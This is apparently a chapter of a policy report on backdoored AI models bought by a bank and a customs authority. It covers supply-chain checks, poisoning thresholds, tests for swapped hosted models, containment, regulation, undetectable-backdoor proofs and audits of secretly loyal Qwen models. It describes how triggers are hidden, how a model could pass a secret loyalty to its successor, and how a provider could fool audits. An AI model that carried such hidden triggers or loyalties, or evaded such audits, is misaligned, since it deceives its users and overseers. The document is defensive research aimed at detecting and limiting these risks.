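Signatures and inventories are of little use to a bank that uses the model on the vendor's server and never receives the files. Some processors and AI chips can help because they contain a secret key from the manufacturer. Before a program runs, the chip computes a checksum of the software and data loaded into its protected memory and signs the result with that key. If the bank has the checksum of the version it approved, it can confirm that the vendor's server is running the same one.

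Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular comparisons of this kind, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. The checksum should also cover the system prompt and the chat template. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker who can swap the system prompt could put a backdoor's trigger in it without changing the weights.

A bank that relies on attested hardware has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who can touch the machine. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from several processors, and the vendor's staff or its cloud provider has that access every day. Attested hardware therefore protects better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest vendor.

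### Screening the training data

None of these instruments examines whether the data itself is clean. A developer can run filters that search for poisoned text, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a very good filter leaves an attacker a realistic chance. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poison. They take the dose needed for a backdoor as 250 documents of 1,150 tokens, or about 287,000 tokens, somewhat less than Souly and colleagues' total. For that much to get through, the attacker has to plant

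287,000 / (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens,

which is 0.00029% of the training data. With a 99% filter, 29 million tokens would do. The calculation assumes that the filter never removes clean text. One that wrongly removed 1% of it would cost the developer a trillion tokens, so developers have a reason to make filters less strict.

The vendor in A has an easier task with its fine-tuning data. It could have two people label each of its 10,000 payments independently and investigate every disagreement. A bribed labeller who marked 20 suspicious payments "release" would probably stand out, unless the second labeller was also bribed.

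Training data is harder to screen when one model writes it for the next. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model with some trait generates text unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that text acquires the trait anyway. This works mainly when both models come from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such data. So a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successor, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its two rules.

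### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the vendor in A skips the second labeller and misses those 20 payments, which all have the same odd phrase in their free-text lines. It does everything else well, training with exactly repeatable arithmetic, building the release on a hardened service and signing the files. The customs authority then checks every record.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
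| Signature on the model files | Valid |
| SLSA build statement | Valid, and it names the vendor's official code |
| Bill of materials | Complete, and it lists the labelling contractor |
| Replay of the training run | Exact match between the declared data and the weights |
| Suspicious payment with the phrase | Released |

If the data was poisoned before the vendor made its first training record, all the records can be true and still not reveal the poisoning. Donaghy and colleagues claim that their audits can detect backdoors planted through undisclosed data, but acknowledge that even a perfect audit does not remove biases that come from the declared data.

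The records would be more useful after the bank or the customs authority noticed a wrong "release". An investigator could search the signed data for the phrase, find the 20 payments and trace them to the contractor. The inventories would then show which other products used that contractor's labels.

### Approving and reversing updates

Even a perfect record of how one version was made does not cover the next. The usual precaution is to pin the version, which means staying on a named release until the buyer agrees to move. The customs authority can do this by keeping its existing files, but the bank needs the vendor to agree to it in the contract. Before moving, either buyer can repeat its acceptance test and compare how the two versions answer the same payments.

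If problems later appear in the new version, the bank will want to return to the old one. Pal, Rai and Nag warn that parts of an AI product depend on each other in ways not recorded in any inventory. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, works only with the exact base model its developer trained it on. The vendor therefore has to restore the whole tested combination. Sanctions lists are an exception, since a bank cannot lawfully return to last month's list. The bank should ask the vendor to keep those lists in a separate file, which can change daily while the weights stay fixed.

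Vendors need their own controls. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each deployment, an independent check that the deployed model is the authorised one, and logs of who approved it and what tests were done first. An intruder with stolen credentials can still get around these controls, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

Pinning has a cost too. It preserves any backdoor in the approved version and delays repairs to known security flaws.

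### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

The bank also needs a way to notice changes that nobody announced. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test that needs only the model's answers. In the basic version, the auditor chooses 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each from a trusted reference and ten from the hosted model. Both models add some randomness to their choice of words, so the answers vary. For any two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions where they have the same token. The auditor calculates

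D = (average k within the reference answers) + (average k within the hosted answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If answers share 12 tokens on average within each set but only 9 across the two, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original D, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

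In trials with compressed or watermarked models, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. When one model was substituted for another, the test detected most substitutions every time, but it detected those between some of Meta's Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Companies often compress models to save money, so the differences are not evidence of sabotage, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

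One experiment is encouraging for a bank that fears a poisoned update. A model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested on unrelated passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the code, the test detected the change more than half the time. Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor might leave a similar trace in ordinary answers. A hidden instruction that appears only with the trigger would leave no such trace, and an attacker could also train the model to stay close to the original.

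The payment product can give only two answers, which provide little information for the test, so the bank would again need access to the model behind the product. It would also have to expect false alarms, since a weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 41% chance of raising at least one in a year.

Other researchers had less success with the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it flagged smaller models with compressed weights less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is how often a 5% test flags an unchanged model. Differences in the software that runs a model could also trigger it. Before relying on the test, the bank should therefore try it on a version of the model that the vendor has deliberately altered.

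Providers could also cheat by recognising test prompts and sending only those to the approved model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by using ordinary user prompts and taking just one hosted answer to each. It ranks that answer among several from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how likely the claimed model is to produce each hosted answer and counts the improbable ones, allowing for legitimate differences in how companies run models. Both tests need access to the reference model, so they suit open-weight models. For a secret model, the bank could save a large set of the model's answers on the day it approves the product and use those as the reference in Gao and colleagues' test.

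### What governments ask of vendors

The joint guidance that Australia and its partners issued in October 2025, and updated in March 2026, covers most of these instruments. It advises organisations to require a bill of materials for both AI and ordinary software, and to check files with checksums and signatures. It also says contracts should give the buyer audit rights, limit how the vendor uses the buyer's data for training, and set out each party's responsibilities, and that suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The guidance is not binding, so a vendor can refuse, and a small customs authority may have little bargaining power.

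The guidance also recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can create the model themselves and verify it with a checksum. With ordinary training, the checksum would almost never match, for the same reasons that Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum. A ministry that copied this advice into a tender would be asking for something few vendors can supply.

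The European Union's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models, whose developers have been required since August 2025 to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes sources in broad terms, so it could help the bank compare base models but not find a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Trade secrets and outside inspectors

Vendors object that their data and training methods are valuable trade secrets. They can also object on security grounds. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping data filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can create poisoned data that passes it.

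People who favour verification reply that the vendor can show its records to a trusted third party without publishing them. The vendor could give the buyer a checksum of the training data when training begins. In a dispute years later, an inspector could use the checksum to confirm that the files the vendor hands over are the originals. The inspector could also replay training steps on the vendor's premises and report only whether the results match the vendor's records.

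The two countries would still have to agree on an inspector. An inspector based in A might receive a secret order from A's government, and the vendor may fear that an inspector from B would pass its methods to competitors there. A jointly appointed team would reduce both risks, but it would need access to every important update as well as the first version.

Britain tried a similar arrangement with Huawei. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, funded by Huawei, examined the source code of the company's network equipment, and from 2014 a board led by British officials oversaw its work. In 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. One problem was that Huawei's build process was too unreliable for the centre to confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. British officials attributed the defects they found to poor engineering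 and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

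## The view that buyers should assume compromise and limit the damage

Britain's inspectors could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment even though they had its source code, and few buyers of an AI product will get that much access. Some people therefore assume that any purchased component may be compromised and arrange the work around it so that a compromised one does little harm. In the formula for the bank's expected loss, these measures lower D, the damage, so they help even if the bank has badly misjudged how likely a backdoor is or how well its tests work.

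The bank also doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. A cap on automatic payments limits the loss whether the cause is a backdoor, a prompt injection or an honest mistake by the vendor. Banks have long protected themselves against their own staff in a similar way, for example by not letting the clerk who enters a large transfer also approve it.

| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
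|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Malware that spreads from the product to other systems | Anything the product does within its own job |
| Blocked outbound connections | Data theft and remote control through an outside server | Secrets hidden in the product's answers |
| Minimal permissions | Creating payments, changing amounts or altering records | Wrong verdicts |
| Transaction limits | One very large wrong "release" | Many small ones |
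| Human approval | Wrongful holds, and any wrong "release" that staff look at | A wrong "release" that nobody looks at |
| Logs the vendor cannot edit | Removal of the evidence | The first uses of a backdoor |
| Second model | A backdoor in only one of the two | A backdoor in both |
| Tested plan to leave the vendor | A shutdown, or the threat of one | Damage done before the buyer notices |

### Isolating the product

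The customs authority can put its screening server on a separate network, behind a firewall that lets payment messages in and verdicts out. Malware like that found in LiteLLM would then find only the passwords and keys on that one machine. NotPetya would have reached far fewer computers if companies had isolated their Ukrainian accounting software this way.

The firewall should also block outbound connections to any address not on a short approved list. That rule would have cut off the SolarWinds implant from its operators, but not the backdoor in M.E.Doc, which sent its data to the vendor's own update server, an address any such list would have included. A stricter arrangement gives the screening server no connection to the vendor. Staff download each update on another machine, test it there and carry it across.

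The bank cannot do this, because its product runs on the vendor's machines. It can still treat the vendor's network as hostile, isolate the connection from its other systems and send only the fields that screening needs. The vendor will still see the names and amounts.

Minimal permissions matter for both buyers. The product should only return a verdict, while separate software moves the money or clears the goods. This also limits leaks like the one in Li and colleagues' experiment, because a product with two possible answers reveals at most one bit per payment. A 16-digit account number contains slightly more than 53 bits, so an attacker would need at least 54 payments to extract one. An agent that can search databases and write emails could send the whole number in one message.

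### When the payload is a wrong decision

Critics of containment object that it protects everything except the decision the bank bought the model to make. None of these barriers stops a backdoored model from answering "release" to a launderer's payment. The answer travels through the permitted channel, in the permitted format, to software that has to act on it, and a firewall can't distinguish it from a legitimate "release".

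Supporters reply that the bank can limit how much money any single decision by the model can release. Suppose rules enforced outside the model prevent any payment above $50,000 from leaving on the model's approval alone and cap payments to each new recipient at $200,000 a month. A launderer moving $10 million in a month would then need at least 200 payments and 50 recipients, with more accounts to open and more chances for someone to notice. The limits do much less against a backdoor meant to let through one small payment, such as a transfer to a person under sanctions.

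Human approval also misses some attacks, because staff normally see only the payments that the product holds. If a backdoor holds a rival ministry's payments, staff can release them, provided there are not too many. But they do not see payments that the backdoor wrongly releases. To catch those, the bank also has to send staff some of the released payments.

If the product holds 2% of 100,000 daily payments, a random check of 1% of the rest adds about 980 cases to the 2,000 that staff already review. When a launderer uses the backdoor n times, the chance that at least one of those payments falls into the sample is

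1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a bank reviews a random 1% of its payments, it has a 1% chance of sampling any one malicious payment. A transaction limit that forces the attacker to make 200 payments raises the chance of sampling at least one to 87%, so the two measures are much stronger together than either is alone. The reviewer must still recognise the sampled payment as suspicious. If only one payment in ten million contains the trigger, a bank that handles 100,000 payments a day will process one about every 100 days and sample one about every 27 years.

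The customs authority can check the AI system it bought without relying on another model. It can open a few released shipments at random, or audit importers' books months later, and still claim any unpaid duty. A bank, by contrast, can rarely recover a payment it has released.

### A second model as a check

The bank could also buy a second screening model and release a payment only if both models clear it. Suppose each model wrongly clears a suspicious payment with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 suspicious payments. This figure no longer holds if a payment contains a trigger that makes one or both models clear it.

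| Suspicious payment | First model clears it | Second model clears it | Both clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, independent errors | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Trigger present, backdoor in the first model only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trigger present, backdoor in a base model that both share | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that the backdoor always works. The reassuring figure of one in 10,000 never applies to a triggered payment. Even in the good case, the bank depends entirely on the second model. If r is the probability that the second model has the same backdoor as the first, a triggered payment gets through with probability

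r + (1 − r) × 0.01.

At r = 0.5 this is 50.5%. To bring it below 5%, the bank would have to be about 96% sure that the models do not share the backdoor.

Unintentional errors also tend to overlap, because models trained on similar past payments miss the same new fraud methods. If each of two models wrongly clears 1% of ordinary suspicious payments and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will clear the same payment with probability 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 31 times in 10,000, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

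Buying from two vendors doesn't guarantee that the models are independent, since both vendors may have adapted the same base model from D or hired the same labelling contractor. The bank may do better with a cruder check that shares no model or training data with the product. Written rules that wrongly clear 20% of suspicious payments would still stop 80% of those containing the backdoor's trigger, whereas an otherwise excellent model with the same backdoor would stop none.

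Many triggers could sit in a payment's free-text line. To catch these, the bank can run each payment through the product twice, once with the line blank, and have staff review any payment that changes from "hold" to "release" when the text is present. Innocent words such as "salary" would cause some of these changes. The comparison would miss a trigger outside the free-text line, such as a combination of currency and receiving bank.

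Using a second model also gives staff more payments to review. If each model holds 2% of payments and they mostly pick different ones, the bank will hold nearly 4%, or almost 4,000 a day. It could hire more reviewers, or apply the second model only to payments above a certain size, which would leave the smaller ones exposed.

### Logs and a plan to leave

An insider at the vendor could delete a hidden instruction after using it, so the bank should keep its own record of every message it sends, along with the answer, the time and the version the vendor claims to be running. If each entry includes a checksum of the entry before it, nobody can alter an old entry undetected without also changing every later one. The bank should regularly copy the latest checksum to a separate place, so that it can tell if an intruder has rebuilt the whole chain.

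Such a log doesn't prevent the first wrong "release", and the bank's copy cannot show what instructions the model received. The contract could require the vendor to send the bank each change to the instructions and settings as it happens. The customs authority can check more than the bank can, because it can keep the old model files and rerun a suspicious payment on the exact version that released it.

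If the buyer finds a backdoor, returning to an earlier version may not help, because that version may contain it too or the vendor may have planted it. The buyer then has to change vendors, and for that it needs its own copies of the labelled payments and test cases, and a connection that works with another vendor's product. The customs authority can keep running the model files it holds in the meantime if the licence allows, but the bank loses its product when the vendor switches it off.

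A plan to have people review payments can require more staff than the bank has. If a reviewer needs two minutes per payment, 100,000 payments take about 3,300 hours, or more than 400 people working an eight-hour day. The bank therefore needs a backup, such as the written rules combined with tighter limits, and should occasionally process a real day's payments with the product turned off.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, found in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) that all the banks it examined generally had fallback plans, such as alternative systems or manual work, for such failures. For critical uses such as trading, a few also had kill switches, which turn off an AI system once it exceeds the bank's risk tolerance. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, told MAS that kill switches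 may not be feasible in some systems, and asked when gentler controls, such as limiting the rate of use or rerouting work, would be enough.

A kill switch can also help an attacker. Someone who can make the product hold thousands of payments at once could force the bank onto its weaker standby on a day they choose. The standby's limits should therefore be stricter than the normal ones.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

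Financial supervisors already require some of these measures from banks that rely on outside technology. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), applies when a bank buys technology services. Its strictest contract rules cover services that support a critical or important function, and payment screening is probably one.

For such a function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the vendor. The vendor must report developments that could seriously affect the service, and must keep serving the bank during a transition period if the bank leaves. The bank must also be able to end the contract if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the vendor protects the integrity or confidentiality of data. An audit right could let the bank's experts examine the screening model's weights on the vendor's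 premises, though a vendor may argue that the clause does not cover this.

DORA also requires banks to consider concentration risk, the danger of depending too heavily on one supplier. Article 29 of the Act, *Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (European Union, 2022), lists two warning signs: a provider that would be hard to replace, and several important contracts with the same provider. If the bank buys its two screening models from different vendors that both adapted D's base model, the second sign is absent, but one backdoor could still defeat both models. MAS's 2024 paper addresses this danger more directly, warning of concentration when several financial institutions, or even their vendors, rely on the same underlying generative model.

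### Britain's critical third parties

Britain supervises a small number of important suppliers directly. The Treasury designates a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee it. According to The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026), the regulators can gather information, assess a company's resilience and make rules for it. EU supervisors have designated 19 companies under a similar arrangement in DORA, according to the same article.

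Britain's first four designations of critical third parties took effect in July 2026 and cover cloud businesses belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that five more followed in November. Oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

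No company is on the list specifically as a developer of AI models. The House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government may need to add AI companies as financial firms use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Even then, a small vendor of payment screening would probably stay outside the regime unless many banks came to depend on it.

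### Singapore's guidelines on AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its final guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in Singapore on 7 October 2026. A bank remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs, and should consider its contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before adopting it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) explains that MAS also expects the bank to get enough assurance from the vendor and to add its own controls where that assurance falls short. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if the risk remains too high. The rules on outside AI take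 full effect in October 2028.

The industry group ASIFMA had objected to parts of the draft. It complained that vendors often change AI products without notice, which makes it hard for a bank to assess each change, and argued that vendors should be responsible for the parts they control. MAS had already found in 2024 that vendors might not report changes they considered immaterial. Some banks had responded by requiring vendors to announce changes under their contracts. A vendor that plants a backdoor is unlikely to announce it, but the clause would give the bank a legal claim if it found an unannounced update.

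### Whether the rules cover hidden behaviour

The three regimes were not designed to find backdoors. British regulators describe their aim as resilience against disruption and failure (Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026)). A screening model that releases one chosen payment but otherwise works normally would not cause any disruption.

Besides covering outages, DORA has security rules that protect the integrity and authenticity of data. A supervisor could reasonably treat a planted "release" as a breach of those rules once someone had found it. But DORA sets no test for a hidden trigger, and a bank could satisfy DORA's contract and exit rules while using a backdoored model.

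MAS comes closest to this view. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that the MAS draft listed data poisoning that corrupts a generative model's answers among the risks. When a vendor does not disclose enough, the remedy in MAS's 2024 paper is compensatory testing, in which the bank tries the model on its own data and scenarios to check that it is stable and unbiased. Such tests can reveal poor performance, but they will miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the bank's data. ASIFMA asked MAS what counts as inadequate disclosure and how the testing should work for commercial and open-source models.

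### When the vendor is outside the jurisdiction

A bank's supervisor can give orders to the bank far more easily than to a foreign vendor. The EU's requirement that vendors have a local subsidiary solves only part of this problem, because EU supervisors may inspect premises outside the EU only if the vendor consents and the host country's authorities have been notified and do not object. They can fine a vendor that withholds information up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service.

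Britain has designated foreign companies directly, including the American companies Bloomberg L.P. and BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. If a designated company breaks the rules, regulators can bar it from serving British financial firms. That gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, but it does not let British inspectors enter a laboratory in another country.

In Singapore, the guidelines place the duty on the bank wherever the vendor is based. The bank can then rely only on its contract, and secrecy laws in the vendor's country may prevent the vendor from honouring an audit clause.

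None of these regimes protects the customs authority, because it is not a financial firm. It would have to negotiate its own audit rights, notice of changes and transition period, although a vendor that already offers those terms to banks will find them harder to refuse.

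## Can an audit show that no backdoor is present?

An auditor can prove that a model has a backdoor by finding a working trigger, but no single test can prove that a model has no backdoor. People who favour inspection and people who would assume the model is compromised therefore disagree about how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure the bank in B or the customs authority in C.

### What a clean test result proves

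Suppose the customs authority draws n payments at random and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model's true rate of wrong answers is q, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time solves

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the authority can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 payments of the kind it tested. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound, and it is useful for judging ordinary errors. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the authority would need 30 million tests without a failure, and someone would have to know the right answer to each.

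The bound also applies only to payments drawn the same way as the test payments, and a launderer doesn't choose a trigger at random. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. A million random sequences would have one chance in 125 million of including the trigger. Even if all million tests came out clean, the rule would limit bad sequences only to 3 in a million, which is up to 375 million possible triggers.

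An audit is worth more if it searches cleverly. As before, p is the probability of a backdoor and d the chance of finding it. Let a be the chance of a false alarm on a clean model. After a clean result,

probability of a backdoor = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

With the bank's invented figure, the probability of a backdoor before the audit (p) is 1.5%. Random testing has a detection rate (d) close to zero, so a system that passes still has a probability of about 1.5%. If d is 90% and the false alarm rate (a) is 1%, passing lowers the probability to about 0.15%. The dispute is mostly over d, which depends on how well the attacker prepared for the audit.

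### False alarms and the base rate

A positive result can also mislead if backdoors are rare. A scanner might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. If a regulator ran it on a million models, 100 of which had backdoors, it would flag about 90 backdoored models and 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
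|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, about 48% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows what proportion of commercial products have backdoors, so a buyer can't reliably estimate how likely an alarm is to be correct.

How long it takes to rule out a false alarm depends on what the scanner reports. Microsoft's scanner outputs a suspected trigger, which the auditor can try on the model. If a method reports only unusual internal activity, the auditor has to investigate for longer. Researchers also need many clean models to show that false alarms are rare. By the 3/n rule, a scanner would have to check about 300 clean models without an alarm to show a false-alarm rate below 1%. Microsoft's researchers tested 13.

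### The undetectability theorem

Better tools might raise d over time, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that they cannot do so for some backdoors. Michael Kim, a co-author, told IEEE Spectrum that the result also covers detection strategies nobody has developed yet (*Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*).

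The paper's example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company find a small change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, that makes the model approve it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

Write h for the model that honest training produces and h̃ for the backdoored one. An auditor is any program D that examines a model for a feasible length of time and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D,

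|Pr[D(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(h) = "backdoored"]|

is negligible. Every feasible audit then raises the alarm as often on honest models as on backdoored ones. In the earlier formula d equals a, so a clean result leaves the probability of a backdoor exactly where it was.

"Undetectable" here means that finding the backdoor would take more computation than any realistic computer could do, as breaking a good cipher would. Someone with unlimited computing power could still find it. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved.

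If the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, the result holds for any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, as much of modern cryptography does. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor is based on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model treats one part of the input as a possible signature on the rest, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no feasible search will find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. Triggers the bank has already caught don't help it predict new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

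Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that backdoors in two simple kinds of network can be undetectable to an auditor who can also read the weights. Both kinds have a single hidden layer whose weights honest training would pick at random. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. The proof for the other kind assumes that a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network is hard to find.

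This second result means that an inspector could replay the whole training run, get identical weights and still miss the backdoor if the vendor had chosen the supposedly random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that they can be trusted if at least one server is honest. The vendor in A could agree to this for its own training, but it would also need the developer in D to have done the same for the base model.

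### What the theorem leaves open

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe their white-box result, which applies to single-layer networks with random weights, as a proof of concept. The products that banks buy have many layers and are trained over many steps. The researchers left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one altered input can learn to alter others.

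The signature-based backdoor works in any model, but an auditor with the weights might notice the components that check signatures, even though they could not trigger the backdoor. The paper's method is not designed to hide these components. The paper also shows that any network can be rebuilt so that further training does not change it, which would preserve the backdoor. A vendor that fine-tuned such a base model would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

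*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later closed part of the gap. It extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their finished models, scrambling them so that nobody can see how they work. The result assumes a powerful form of obfuscation that makes two programs of the same size impossible to tell apart if they compute the same thing. The customs authority can defend against this simply by refusing scrambled models.

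*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but impossible for classes of function rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can in principle represent such functions, though that doesn't mean an attacker can easily get one into a working payment model.

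### Poisoned data and cryptographic hiding

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who plants the hidden rule only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get this kind of protection. The training process has to learn the rule from those examples, so an auditor with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule too hard for the auditor to learn, because the model could not learn it either.

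Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard rule depended on the sum of all 16 numbers after each was multiplied by a secret factor. The attacker and the auditor had the same number of examples, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Secret rule | How accurately the attacked model followed it | How accurately the auditor reconstructed it |
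|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sum with secret multipliers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised much of their training data but could not apply the rule to new inputs, so the backdoor did not work.

This limits which attackers the theorem covers. A stranger who leaves poisoned text on the web, or a labeller who marks suspicious payments "release", cannot plant a cryptographically protected backdoor that way, but a dishonest developer can, because it also controls the random numbers and can write into the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that put cryptographic functions straight into the weights of a transformer, the design behind current language models.

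Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not discovering that one exists. The auditor needs a representative set of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and the customs authority has no such set before something goes wrong. Kaneko also tried to produce examples with an existing trigger-search tool, which had to be given the payload. This worked almost as efficiently as using true examples when the trigger was one or two strings, but when it required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. After an incident, the authority might have enough triggered payments to work out the rest of the rule.

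### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might be able to neutralise a backdoor even if it is undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed smoothing, in which the buyer adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. A trigger that depends on a tiny change then loses its effect. The buyer has to know roughly how large the attacker's change is, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change.

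Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious maker can do worse and corrupt the model's answers on every input near the chosen one. In their example, a tax office buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns, and the maker adds a secret list of people whose returns always pass, or sells tax evaders a way of writing their address that gets a return approved. Their solution is meant to remove a backdoor without having to find it, which they compare to washing one's hands to remove germs that nobody can see.

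The method never relies on the model's answer to the suspicious input. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 25, the user picks a random number such as 60 and asks for

37 + 60 = 97, then 25 − 60 = 65 (because −35 + 100 = 65), then 97 + 65 = 62.

The answer is right if all three steps are right, which happens about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who had rigged the sum 37 + 25 would gain almost nothing, because the program hardly ever receives that sum.

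Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some prediction tasks. If the correct risk score were close to a weighted sum of a payment's features, the bank could request scores for several random payments, each resembling ordinary traffic, and combine those scores into one for the real payment. The proof relies only on properties of the model that the buyer can check. The method needs only query access, so it would suit a hosted product that returns scores.

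The approach requires the correct answers to be close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or another function with suitable structure, such as a shallow decision tree. Judging whether a payment is suspicious involves names, free text and context, and there is no obvious way to split that judgement into judgements about random payments whose answers can be combined. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

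### An audit of secretly loyal models

The theorem concerns the best possible attacker. Lamerton and Roger (May 2026) tested ordinary black-box audits against a less sophisticated one. They audited their three Qwen models, which had a secret loyalty to a politician, using direct questions, two kinds of prefilled answer, plain text and invented user messages. For each technique, they collected 30 answers, three to each of ten prompts.

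They repeated the audit at five levels of knowledge. The table pools the five techniques, so each figure comes from 150 completions.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, and what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
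| The same as the second row, and the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the principal and what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Finding nothing does not rule out a low detection rate. With no detections in 30 completions, the 95% interval for a single technique's detection rate runs from 0 to 11%, and with none in 150 it runs from 0 to 2%. An audit with thousands of completions might have found something. Lamerton and Roger had earlier published results from ten completions per technique, and in those, direct questions never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the principal. With 30 completions, direct questions revealed it 10% to 17% of the time.

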